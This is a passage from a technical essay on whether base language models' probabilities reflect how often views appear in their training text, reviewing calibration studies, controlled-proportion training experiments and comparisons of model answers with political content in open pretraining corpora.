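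$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$$

Although 74% of the text expresses the view, a perfect model assigns it a probability of 38%. A researcher who took 38% as an estimate of the view's prevalence would wrongly conclude that most of the text rejects it.

| Probability that the prompt comes from a textbook | Model's probability for the view |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 40% | 56% |
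| 70% | 38% |
| 100% | 20% |

Only a prompt that leaves the textbook share at 10%, its share of the corpus, gives the right answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a source given the prompt is proportional to its share of the corpus times the probability of the prompt in that source:

$$P(\text{source} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{source}) \times P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{source})$$

The weights stay correct if the prompt is equally likely in every source. To move the odds that the text is from a textbook rather than a forum post from 1:9 to 7:3, the prompt has to be 21 times as likely in a textbook as in a forum post. A single technical term, such as "axillary" instead of "underarm", could plausibly make that much difference, and so could a line that begins "Question 4."

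*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, describes a similar mixture at the level of individual authors, in which the model's probability for a string is a weighted sum over the writing styles in its training text. It cites a result that, under some technical conditions, a long enough prompt can make the model behave like any single component of the mixture. Longer prompts therefore make the format clearer but can also make prevalence harder to estimate, because each added sentence is more evidence about who is writing.

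The formula suggests two corrections. The first is to use short, plain prompts that could open almost any kind of page. The second is to measure each source separately, with one prompt that is clearly a forum post and another that is clearly a textbook, and then weight the results by each source's share of the corpus. In the example this gives 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74% again. The second correction is more principled, but it requires knowing the mix of sources, which for a private corpus is usually as secret as the text.

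The source matters more when the sources disagree more. In the example, a perfect model would give a probability between 20% and 80% for any prompt. If forums and textbooks both asserted the view 74% of the time, it would give 74% for every prompt. Differences between the results for paraphrases of a prompt are therefore partly error and partly due to real differences between the kinds of text the paraphrases resemble.

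### Early evidence on calibration

Much of the published evidence on base models' probabilities is about calibration, which compares the probability a model gives an answer with how often such answers are correct, not with how often they appear in text. In a calibrated model, for example, about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are correct.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because the models were biased against that option. Kadavath and colleagues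 did not expect good calibration when the prompt listed no options, since different wordings of the same answer would then split the probability.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes two well-known charts comparing GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on a set of exam questions. Confidence followed accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen a similar loss of calibration after preference training, and found that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. That temperature changes probabilities of 95% and 5% to about 76% and 24%.

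Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration charts. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. More recent evidence comes mainly from researchers working with open models.

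### Calibration of meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, and the most relevant to prevalence estimates because it measures the probability of a meaning instead of a letter. For each question they sampled answers at temperature 1. A second model, Qwen3-14B, reduced full-sentence answers to a short standard form. For factual questions it also grouped forms with the same meaning, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA", while for mathematics simple string matching was usually enough. The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the model counts as correct if that group matches the reference answer.

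Next-token training doesn't involve meanings directly, so it isn't obvious why these confidences should be accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation with a miscalibrated model. Suppose that on a large set of questions it puts 70% on its most probable meaning but is right only 60% of the time. Scaling down the probability of every wording of that meaning, so that they total 60%, would lower the average loss on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673. They prove that a model is calibrated on its most probable meanings if and only if no rule for rescaling their probabilities according to its confidence would lower the loss, a condition they call local loss optimality.

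*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses a simpler version of the argument with a single threshold. It rescales the probabilities of all answers above the threshold and shows that the calibration error there equals the slope of the loss with respect to the scaling factor. If the slope isn't zero, training could still easily reduce the loss.

The theorem doesn't show whether training will find the improvement, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes any improvement the model could easily learn. This is plausible for large base models, whose developers watch the loss on unseen text and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point, which may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

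The central condition of the theory is that a base model should be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, because the change is then easy to learn. The model doesn't have to be able to identify the correct answer. It needs to predict its answers because it writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" a less likely final answer, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, before the wording is fixed as "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". This requires some internal estimate of how likely the final answer is to be Paris. The formal support for this step is partial, because Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the model could carry out the change if it had access to these running estimates, but not that training will produce it.

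Tests of the theory covered base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, plus Microsoft's Phi-4, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four sets: school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and deliberately hard factual questions (SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five examples and called for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). There were more than 650 evaluations in all.

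| Setting | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, short answer or sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated, at every size |
| Base model, chain of thought | No guarantee | Underconfident in mathematics |
| Instruction-tuned model, any style | No guarantee | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Supervised tuning only (one Mistral model) | Calibrated | Much better than after DPO |
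| Supervised tuning, then DPO (same lineage) | No guarantee | Clearly miscalibrated |

On competition mathematics, the base version of Qwen3-8B had calibration errors of 0.017 for short answers and 0.031 for sentences, so its confidence and accuracy differed by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points on average. With chain of thought, the error rose to 0.203. The tuned version's errors ranged from 0.126 to 0.947, depending on the answer style.

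The comparison of supervised tuning with DPO is the best evidence about what causes overconfidence, though it covers only one family of models. Supervised tuning on example replies uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the argument still applies to it. DPO optimises a different objective, which does not necessarily penalise overconfidence. Overconfidence after post-training also appears elsewhere, such as in the versions of Llama-3.1-8B that *DiCal* (2026) examines.

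With chain of thought, the model often can't predict its answer until it has done the working. The base models' most frequent answers to school problems were almost always right but appeared in far fewer than all of the samples, so the models were underconfident. This is a reason to ask for the verdict straight away when estimating prevalence. A model that first writes about aluminium salts may give a different distribution of verdicts from the one it would have given at once.

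Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the central condition directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to state final answers immediately, in the same proportions as the original model would eventually give them. Across the five sizes and three answer styles, models whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated. I find this evidence encouraging but not strong, because there are only 15 data points and most of the hard-to-predict cases used chain of thought.

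The theory and the tests cover only the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. If there are just two views, the share of one fixes the share of the other, but with five, a model could be perfectly calibrated on the leading view and still divide the rest wrongly. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect their argument to extend to the full distribution, because there are too many possible corrections for a model to learn them all.

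### Why calibration is not frequency matching

These experiments compared base models' probabilities with answer keys, and none counted how often each answer appears in the training text. So the results don't show that a base model gives an answer 70% probability when 70% of the text gives that answer.

In the theorem, however, the "correct" answer is the continuation that appears in the data. If the data are web pages, calibration means that, among prompts where the model gives its most probable view 70%, the pages express that view 70% of the time on average. This is close to frequency matching and is probably the theory's most useful result here, but it holds only on average. The model could give 70% on two topics where the real shares are 90% and 50%, and the errors would cancel. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the extreme case of a model that always states 70% confidence and is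 right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated even though its confidence contains no information about any particular question.

Switching from text to truth adds a second gap. The table below describes three invented models, each tested on 100 two-answer questions.

| Majority view's share of the text | Questions where the majority is right | What the model does | Calibrated against truth? | Matches the text? |
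|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | Gives the majority view 80% | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 80 | Gives the true answer 100% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 95 | Gives the majority view 60% | No, underconfident | Yes |

The first model is calibrated over the whole set, yet on 20 of the questions it puts 80% on a popular error, which the other 80 questions offset in the average. The second puts more probability on the true answer even on the 20 questions where most of the text is wrong, so it would be a very poor measure of prevalence despite its perfect calibration. The third would be an ideal measure of prevalence but would score worse on a calibration test. Matching the text's frequencies gives calibration against truth only when the text is itself calibrated, meaning that views with 80% of the text are right 80% of the time, and there is no general reason to expect that.

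The difference should be easiest to see with misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their result could fail on TruthfulQA, because its answer key doesn't resemble a sample of the text that models learn from. Kadavath and colleagues nevertheless found good calibration there when the prompt included the answer options. This may be because lettered options resemble an exam paper, which could make the model more likely to give official answers. If so, the format that gives the best calibration on misconceptions may be one of the worst for estimating how common they are.

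No calibration test can also determine why a model splits its probability 60/40 between two answers. The training text may be divided, or it may be unanimous and the model may have learned it poorly. The second explanation is usually more likely for hard factual questions like those in SimpleQA, since few writers dispute the year in which an obscure prize was awarded. A 60/40 split therefore doesn't by itself show that both answers are common in the text.

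## Experiments in which the training proportions are known

To test whether a 60/40 split in a model's answers reflects its training text, researchers can train a model on text with that split. Several groups have run roughly this experiment, and the results mostly favour the method. When training covers the whole text, samples from the model match the known share to within a few percentage points. Wrong answers that all follow one rule usually get a probability close to their frequency in the training text. Haphazard wrong answers get less, so the method overestimates how common the right answer is. But none of these groups pretrained a full-size model on opinions in known proportions.

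### The share of female patients

Huang and colleagues tested their sampling procedure on models fine-tuned on ChatDoctor, a public collection of conversations between patients and doctors. They built three training sets for each of three proportions of female patients: 30%, 50% and 70%. Each set had 6,500 conversations, and they trained a separate copy of each model on each set. The models were Llama-1, Llama-3 and Pythia, all with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters.

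They also trained in two ways, with the loss covering either every token of the conversation, as in pretraining, or only the doctor's reply, as is common when training a chatbot. The table gives the average error of the estimate in percentage points.

| Model | Loss covers | 30% female | 50% female | 70% female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | Whole conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3 | Whole conversation | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
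| Pythia | Whole conversation | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-1 | Reply only | 36.5 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3 | Reply only | 23.6 | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| Pythia | Reply only | 46.8 | 23.5 | 10.3 |

The whole-conversation results are good evidence for the method, because the estimate changed with the true proportion in the training text. The starting model and the prompts stayed the same, and only that proportion varied.

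Sampling noise explains only part of the remaining error. With 6,000 answers, the standard error at 50% is about 0.6 points, or somewhat more after discarding unclear answers. The error also depends on the wording of the prompt. Huang and colleagues started the patient's message with one of three nearly identical greetings, and for Llama-3 at a true share of 50%, these gave average errors of 1.5, 2.2 and 5.2 points. Averaging the three estimates reduced the error to 1.3 points. The table may also slightly understate Llama-3's error, since a separate test at temperature 1 estimated the share at 35.5% when it was 30%.

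Training on replies alone gave far worse results, probably because it never adjusts the model's predictions of the patient's own message. That message is where the patient's sex mostly shows, through phrases like "my daughter" or a mention of pregnancy. When the true share was 30%, Llama-1's average error was 36.5 points. An error that large can only be an overestimate, so its estimate must have been about 67%. If its error at 50% was also upward, its estimates were between 65% and 72% whatever the true share was, and the small error at 70% was a coincidence.

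Before fine-tuning, the same prompts produced female patients 64.2% of the time from Llama-1, 62.6% from Llama-3 and 67.7% from Pythia. Huang and colleagues suggest that this earlier distribution pulled the reply-only estimates towards itself. This fits the Llama-1 results well, but it can't fully explain Pythia's estimate of about 77% for the 30% sets, which was nine points above its rate before fine-tuning.

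In the 29,791 ChatDoctor conversations that Huang and colleagues could label by sex, 64.5% of the patients were female. Llama-1 and Pythia came out before ChatDoctor, so they can't have trained on it, yet their starting figures were within about three points of that share. Perhaps women write about two thirds of the medical questions on the web, and the models had picked this up in pretraining. But the match could easily be a coincidence, because a similar comparison for diagnoses shows a very poor match.

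### Diagnoses, and why asking the model doesn't work

For the diagnoses, Huang and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 conversations. Mental disorders were the main concern in 5.1% of them, digestive disorders in 12.7%, and childbirth, including pregnancy and infertility, in 10.6%. When the loss was computed on the whole conversation, the errors for mental and digestive disorders were between 0.6 and 1.9 percentage points. These errors are small in absolute terms, but 1.8 points is about a third of a true share of 5.1%, so the method is less useful for rare views.

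Training on replies alone reduced accuracy much less here than it did for the patient's sex, with errors of 1.4 to 3.9 points for the same two diagnoses. Doctors usually discuss the diagnosis in their replies, so the model still learned from text that contained it.

The exception was childbirth. Even with whole-conversation training, the models produced childbirth questions only about 4 to 6% of the time, roughly half the true share. Llama-3 had produced them just 0.3% of the time before fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had suppressed the topic. That explanation fits poorly with Llama-1 and Pythia, which were plain base models and apparently also started below 1%. Alternatively, people who write to a doctor about a pregnancy may seldom open with "I have a medical question", in which case the prompt would select other kinds of message, as in the example of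 forums and textbooks.

Huang and colleagues also asked the models for the share directly, which is much less work than sampling thousands of answers. Their prompt ended in "The female ratio is". After whole-conversation training, Llama-1 was off by 23, 8 and 19 points for true shares of 30%, 50% and 70%. A model that always answered "about half" would do roughly as well. Pythia gave no usable answer.

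When asked directly, Llama-1 came within 0.2 points of the true share of digestive disorders. But its error was the same in all three trained copies and almost identical under both kinds of training, so it seems to have repeated a figure near 12.5% that happened to be right. Asking a model about its training data is no substitute for sampling from the model.

A more expensive method partly corrects the estimates for reply-only models. Huang and colleagues trained 35 to 42 extra copies of a model on other ChatDoctor conversations, with known female shares from 20% to 80%. They counted how often telltale words such as "female" and "ovaries" appeared in each copy's output, and fitted a rule that converts these counts into a share. For Llama-1, this cut the average reply-only error from about 18 points to about 9. The method requires knowing which model the target started from. When the extra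 copies came from Llama-3 and the target from Llama-1, the reply-only error rose from about 7 points to about 20. Applying the method to a pretraining corpus would take dozens of pretraining runs on similar text, which hardly anyone outside a large developer could afford.

A patient's sex is also an easier target than an opinion, because many words in a message indicate it, which makes it easy to label. All the training text came from one kind of source, and the models went through it five times immediately before the test. Huang and colleagues leave estimating the distribution of opinions in a news dataset to future work.

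### Two biographies of the same person

Rival views contradict each other, whereas one patient being female in the medical conversations doesn't contradict another being male. A model might handle contradictions differently, for instance by settling on one side. For *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) built a training set to study such conflicts. They invented 2,000 people and wrote a short Wikipedia-style biography of each. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that changed the university or the employer. For example, one biography of Niels Cavalli says he went to the University of Ukopnwm, and the other says the University of Ohfgrgr. Because the people and institutions are fictitious, nothing in the earlier pretraining should favour either version, and the true split is 50/50.

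Pham and colleagues trained four models further on these biographies. They then gave each model the start of a biography, up to "University of", and recorded the probabilities of the next token. Every invented name begins with a different token, so the first token is enough to identify each version. The figures below are averages over 1,000 people and five wordings of the prompt.

| Model | First version | Second version | First version's share of the two | Leftover |
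|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.434 | 0.414 | 51% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.396 | 0.398 | 50% | 0.21 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.339 | 0.354 | 49% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.366 | 0.373 | 50% | 0.26 |

This is weaker evidence for frequency matching than it seems, because which university counts as the "first version" is essentially arbitrary. If a model gave 80% to one university and 5% to the other for every person, and which university got the 80% varied at random, the averages would still be almost equal.

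The results for individual people show that the models had usually learned both versions. Each version was among the two most probable tokens in 74% to 89% of runs, and outside the top five in only 4% to 7%. For about two thirds of the people (about half with GPT-2 XL), each version came first under at least one of the five wordings, as one would expect if the two probabilities were close and small changes in the prompt changed which was higher. So when the text is evenly divided, the most probable answer to a single prompt is weak evidence of which version is more common.

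An even split is also limited as a test because a model could learn the two candidate answers without learning how often each occurs, and still divide its probability equally. Pham and colleagues were studying where conflicts arise inside a model, so they had no need to vary the ratio. A test of frequency matching needs unequal shares, such as the 30% and 70% in the medical experiment.

Pham and colleagues also read off an intermediate prediction at each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, which gives some idea of how the split arises. Until about layer 40, a model trained on conflicting biographies grew more confident at the same pace as one trained without conflicts. It then became less certain. They tentatively conclude that separate parts of the network retrieve each version, and that the prompt determines which signal is stronger. If so, the model retains both views, which a prevalence estimate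 requires.

Pham and colleagues repeated the work with conflicting versions of real facts. They tried to flip each model's answer by replacing the output of one layer with that of a model trained without the conflict. At the most effective layer, this worked for 62% of invented cases but 43% of real ones in Llama-3.2-1B, and for 67% and 30% in OPT-2.7B. They think one reason for the gap is that the real names had already appeared in the pretraining text, in proportions nobody controlled. Huang and colleagues' reply-only models have a similar problem, because fine-tuning adds text to an existing distribution and the final probabilities can reflect both. Pham and colleagues also caution that conflicts created by fine-tuning may not resemble those that arise naturally in pretraining. They trained their models on the biographies 20 or 40 times, far more often than most web pages are repeated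 in pretraining.

Two views that are equally common in the training text won't necessarily get equal probability from the model if their supporters write differently. *Formality is Favored* (2024), cited by Pham and colleagues, found that models trained on conflicting text lean towards formal, well-written versions with fewer spelling errors. A prevalence estimate may therefore be too high for views that appear mainly in edited prose and too low for those that people mostly express in hasty posts.

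### Random errors and consistent errors

Krestnikov used mathematics to test whether a correct answer gets more probability than its frequency alone would give it. The Niels Cavalli example can't test this because neither of his universities is the right answer. Krestnikov's main training sets contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so half the solutions are right.

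The sets differ in the kind of error they contain. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. With random errors, a wrong solution contains an arbitrary slip and might end in 2x + 11. With consistent errors, every wrong solution to that type of problem follows the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in the bracket, which gives 2x + 5.

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on these sets. The score is the right solution's share of the total probability the model gives to that solution and to every wrong solution the generating program could have written. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would therefore score exactly 50%.

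| Parameters | Against random errors | Against one false rule | Against one false rule, equal lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, right solutions got 59.0% against random errors, so using this model to estimate their share of the training text would give an answer about nine points too high. A second training set, from a different program, gave 59.4%.

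The smaller models scored low because they had not learned the mathematics well and spread probability over solutions that never appeared in the text, not because they preferred wrong answers. Krestnikov measured this effect on a related set that contained no wrong solutions, where the score should be 100%. The largest model scored 99.7% and the smallest 64.1%.

Correct solutions scored between 43.5% and 48.8% against solutions that followed one consistent false rule. The length effect described earlier explains most of the shortfall from 50%, the figure frequency matching predicts. When the solutions were equal in length, the largest model scored 49.3%. It had learned a false system of algebra alongside the true one and gave them nearly equal weight.

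The same contrast appeared in larger models with a more modern design and 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. On unseen problems, they gave right solutions 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a consistent rule. These models are still small by current standards, and their training text was all mathematics, so the nine-point figure shouldn't be used to correct estimates for web text.

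Krestnikov first explained the advantage of right answers by the idea that true rules are simpler to store than a collection of random errors, but the experiments designed to confirm this did not do so. In one, the false rule added an offset to the result of a multiplication, taken from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If models gave less probability to rules that take more memory, the right answer's share should have risen with the size of the table. At 86 million parameters, it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that more complex falsehoods lose more probability.

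That experiment also produced an exception to the main result. With a table of one constant, the errors follow a single fixed rule, yet the right answer got 55.6%. This rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why that matters. So models usually fail to filter out consistent errors, but nobody knows exactly which ones they do filter out.

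Krestnikov also trained models on real prose, using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs with names swapped consistently in half of the training text, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models gave the original paragraph a higher probability than its altered version in 46% to 49% of cases. Consistent falsehoods therefore again did as well as the truth, although this test lacked the control for length.

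The matching test with random swaps failed because each true name had about 2,800 possible false ones, and the tiny probabilities on them added up. A model trained only on unaltered Wikipedia should have given nearly all the probability to the true name, but even the largest gave it only 5.6%. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings corrects one bias, but a very long list of unlikely wordings can introduce another when the model is weak.

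### Unequal numbers of right and wrong answers

Krestnikov's experiments that vary the ratio of right to wrong solutions are the most relevant to estimating prevalence. One gave each problem one right solution and one, two or four solutions with random errors. Each row of results is an average over two 86-million-parameter models.

| Wrong solutions per right one | Right solutions' share of the text | Right solutions' share of the probability | Same, equal lengths only |
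|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

(The first row is below 59.0% because this experiment used a looser rule for which problems to include.)

The probability falls as the true share falls, but by less. When the true share drops 30 points, from 50% to 20%, the estimate drops 20 points, or 26 if lengths are equal. At a true share of 20%, the estimate is 11 to 16 points too high. That would be a serious error for anyone who needed the actual percentage, but someone who only wanted to know whether most of the solutions were wrong would still get the correct answer in the last two rows.

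When the errors were consistent, Krestnikov varied the ratio only for the smallest model and used a different measure, which was how often the wrong solution was more probable than the right one.

| Wrong solutions' share of the text | Problems on which the wrong solution was more probable |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

These percentages are shares of problems, so they should not match the left-hand column. A perfect frequency matcher would assign the wrong solution a higher probability on every problem when wrong solutions made up 60% of the text. The model gave the correct solution the higher probability on 28% of problems at 60%, and on 10% at 80%. So even where frequency matching holds well on average, an estimate for one question can fall on the wrong side of 50%, especially if the text is closely divided. A model with 3.5 million parameters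 is a poor guide to how large this error would be in a modern one. Still, a researcher sorting questions by which answer is more common in the text would be sensible to set aside those with estimates near 50%.

### Errors that a model can predict

Most popular misconceptions are predictable, even though no single formal rule produces them. For example, someone who hears the question about antiperspirants can guess the myth. Krestnikov tested the effect of predictability with multiplication problems. In the main versions, the wrong answer was the right answer plus an offset from a fixed table of ten, and certain digits in the problem determined the offset. The models could learn the pattern when only one digit mattered, but the pattern was harder to learn when the offset depended on the sum of two or three digits.

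| What determines the wrong answer | Right answer's share |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.5–56.8% |
| A formula that the models never learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| Two or three digits (two smallest models only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| One digit | 43.1–44.7% |

These results are for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. In every row, half of the training solutions were right, and the score compared the right answer with the same list of possible wrong ones. The right answer lost its advantage once models could predict the error, and its share fell below 50% with the easiest pattern.

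At 474 million parameters, the model still favored the right answer over the wrong answer used in the text, giving it 65% of their combined probability. Combining these figures gives a rough breakdown of 43% for the right answer, 23% for the wrong answer in the text, and a third for wrong answers that never appeared with that problem. The models had apparently only partly learned the pattern. They may also have been less sure of the correct arithmetic, since the sets with random and predictable errors contained different problems, and Krestnikov can't separate the two explanations.

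The experiment supports the view that a model doesn't give an answer a lower probability just because it is false. If this holds for ordinary language, the probability of a well-known myth should roughly match how common it is in the training text, because its content is predictable from the question. Estimates should be less reliable for questions that people get wrong in many different ways, such as the date of a minor battle, and would be biased towards the right answer.

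### Political text

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying the kind of opinion whose prevalence people usually want to estimate. Governments that control the press also influence what text is available for training. To test the effect, Waight and colleagues further pretrained a model on media coordinated by the Chinese state. Its answers about China's political institutions and leaders became more favourable. Because the training text was real political writing, this is better evidence than experiments with algebra or invented biographies that the views in a corpus affect the views in a model's answers.

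That result is evidence only about the direction of the effect, though. Frequency matching predicts that a model will answer more favourably after training on more favourable text, but so would a model that exaggerated every majority, or one whose answers shifted only half as much as the text did. To tell these apart, researchers would have to add articles for and against many claims to an ordinary pretraining corpus, with 20%, 50% or 80% of the articles on each claim in favour, and compare the model's answer probabilities with those shares. Krestnikov's models are the only ones in these experiments trained from scratch on controlled proportions, and their training text was mathematics and altered encyclopedia paragraphs.

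Waight and colleagues also audited commercial models and report that questions asked in Chinese brought more positive responses about China's institutions and leaders than the same questions in English. This fits the idea that the language of the prompt works like the formal wording in the textbook example. Chinese text about the Chinese government comes more often from state-controlled media, so a question in Chinese should bring out a different mix of views. Later training, which commercial models go through in every language they support, may also contribute to the difference. If the language of the prompt is the main cause, the correction would have to measure each language separately, as well as each kind of source.

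## Comparisons with real training corpora

When a developer publishes its training text, researchers can count the views in it and compare the counts with the answers of a model trained on it. On broad political issues, models lean the same way as their training text, but the studies so far have mostly used statistics that can't show whether they lean to the same degree.

### Counting a view

To count a view in an open corpus, researchers:

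1. Collect documents, either by drawing a random sample or by searching for keywords.
2. Label each document as supporting the view, opposing it or taking no side, usually with a language model.
3. Divide the number of supporting documents by the number that take a side.

A random sample avoids the gaps that keywords leave, but most of its documents are irrelevant. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled 200,000 to 300,000 documents from each of four pretraining corpora and used Llama-3.1-70B to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In Dolma, 4.2% were left-leaning and 1.5% were right-leaning. Together these make up about 17,000 documents, which is plenty for a broad issue such as social welfare.

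Finding documents about a narrow claim requires a keyword search, because a random sample would contain almost none. Jia and colleagues estimate that about 4,200 documents in Dolma take a side on antiperspirants. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, Dolma holds over two billion documents, and a random sample of 300,000 would probably include at most one of those 4,200.

With samples this large, labelling errors matter more than sampling error. On 4,434 news articles that experts had labelled, the left-right classifier was correct 75% of the time, and it labelled 14% of the neutral articles left-leaning. It must make that mistake less often on ordinary web pages, since it labelled only 4.2% of Dolma left-leaning in total, but nobody measured its error rate there. If it mislabelled 1% of neutral pages as left-leaning, those pages would make up over a fifth of the left-leaning total.

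Ceron and colleagues also checked which news outlets the documents came from. After correcting for the many left-leaning outlets on their list, they found that 59% of the Dolma documents from outlets with a known lean came from left-leaning ones. The classifier's labels imply a larger left-leaning majority of 73%.

Stances on particular policies are harder to label. Two students labelled 200 Dolma documents by hand, and their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier averaged 0.65 on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 0.29. The table compares the two sets of labels, counting only documents that take a side.

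| Policy | Support in Dolma, by classifier | Support in 200 documents, by hand | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 92% | 68% | 0.78 |
| Social welfare | 89% | 75% | 0.60 |
| Liberal society | 88% | 80% | 0.58 |
| Open foreign policy | 50% | 49% | 0.73 |
| Law and order | 41% | 53% | 0.53 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 30% | 47% | 0.83 |
| Liberal economic policy | 28% | 76% | 0.57 |
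| Restrictive financial policy | 22% | 36% | 0.60 |

On liberal economic policy, the classifier found mostly opposition and the students found mostly support. The 200 documents may not be a random sample of the rest, and a set with more right-leaning documents would explain part of the gap. But the students also agreed with each other least on this policy (0.39), so the 28% is not very reliable. When a model's answers don't match such a count, the error may be in the count.

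### Eight policies

Ceron and colleagues compared these counts with the answers of three base models whose training data do not overlap. OLMo2-13B was trained on Dolma and then on Dolmino, a smaller and more heavily filtered set. Falcon2-11B was trained on RefinedWeb, and Pythia-12B was trained on the Pile.

The questions were 239 policy statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week. Each statement had six versions, including a negation and a reversal, and each version went into 12 prompts. Sampling 30 answers per prompt gave 2,160 answers per statement.

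The score for a statement is

$$S = \frac{A - D}{A + D}$$

where $A$ is the number of answers that agree and $D$ the number that disagree. The documents get a score of the same form, from the numbers that support and oppose a policy. A score converts to a share of support as $(1+S)/2$, so 0.6 means 80%.

Ceron and colleagues, however, gave more weight to statements with one-sided answers when they combined statement scores into policy scores. Two statements that score 0.8 and −0.2 have a plain average of 0.3, or 65% support, but a weighted score of 0.6, or 80% support. The models' policy scores are therefore not shares of answers, even before any comparison with the text.

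| Model | Text | Correlation over eight policies |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 base | Dolma | 0.88 |
| OLMo2 base | Dolmino | 0.91 |
| Falcon2 base | RefinedWeb | 0.82 |
| Pythia base | The Pile | 0.63 (not significant) |
| OLMo2 after instruction tuning | Instruction-tuning data | 0.93 |
| OLMo2 after DPO | Preference data | 0.93 |
| OLMo2 final version | Preference data | 0.92 |

The main result is a mean correlation of 0.87 across seven pairs. Five of the pairs involve OLMo2, and three of those use a tuned version. The four base-model pairs average 0.81. Each correlation is computed from only eight points, one for each policy, so the 95% confidence interval for OLMo2's 0.88 runs from about 0.46 to 0.98.

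The pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.97 to 0.99, so OLMo2 would probably have matched RefinedWeb or the Pile about as well as it matched Dolma. The result therefore isn't evidence that a model reflects its own corpus instead of web text in general. It does suggest that researchers studying a model with private training data may be able to use a public corpus as a fair substitute on broad issues, though maybe not on narrow ones such as magnet therapy, where Jia and colleagues' counts differed widely between corpora.

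The base models' leanings were weak. In Dolma, about nine in ten documents that take a side favour environmental protection, social welfare and a liberal society, so a model that matched the text would have favoured all three strongly. Ceron and colleagues attribute the weak signal to inconsistent answers. If a model agrees with both a statement and its negation, the two answers cancel out and the score is near zero, whatever the text contained. The questionnaire showed no match between the models and the text, but inconsistent answers may have hidden one.

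The direction was much more stable. All three base models favoured and opposed the same policies, except that Pythia slightly favoured restrictive migration policy. OLMo2 still leaned the same way after instruction tuning and DPO, and its answers were more consistent. This suggests that pretraining sets the direction, although the tuning data could have reinforced it. The instruction-tuning data contain 12 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with fewer than 3 in Dolma.

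Foreign policy was the exception. The base models supported an open foreign policy, while the pretraining documents were about evenly split or slightly opposed. Ceron and colleagues read the material and found that the test statements were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were about the Middle East, Ukraine, Guantanamo and US trade. A model can match its training text closely on both subjects and still appear not to match it in this comparison, because "open foreign policy" covers two different sets of opinions, so the documents counted and the questions asked need to concern the same claim.

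### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

Narrower questions reduce that problem. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with both its training text and the public on 32 US Supreme Court cases. The cases come from an existing survey in which at least 1,500 people per case said whether they supported the ruling.

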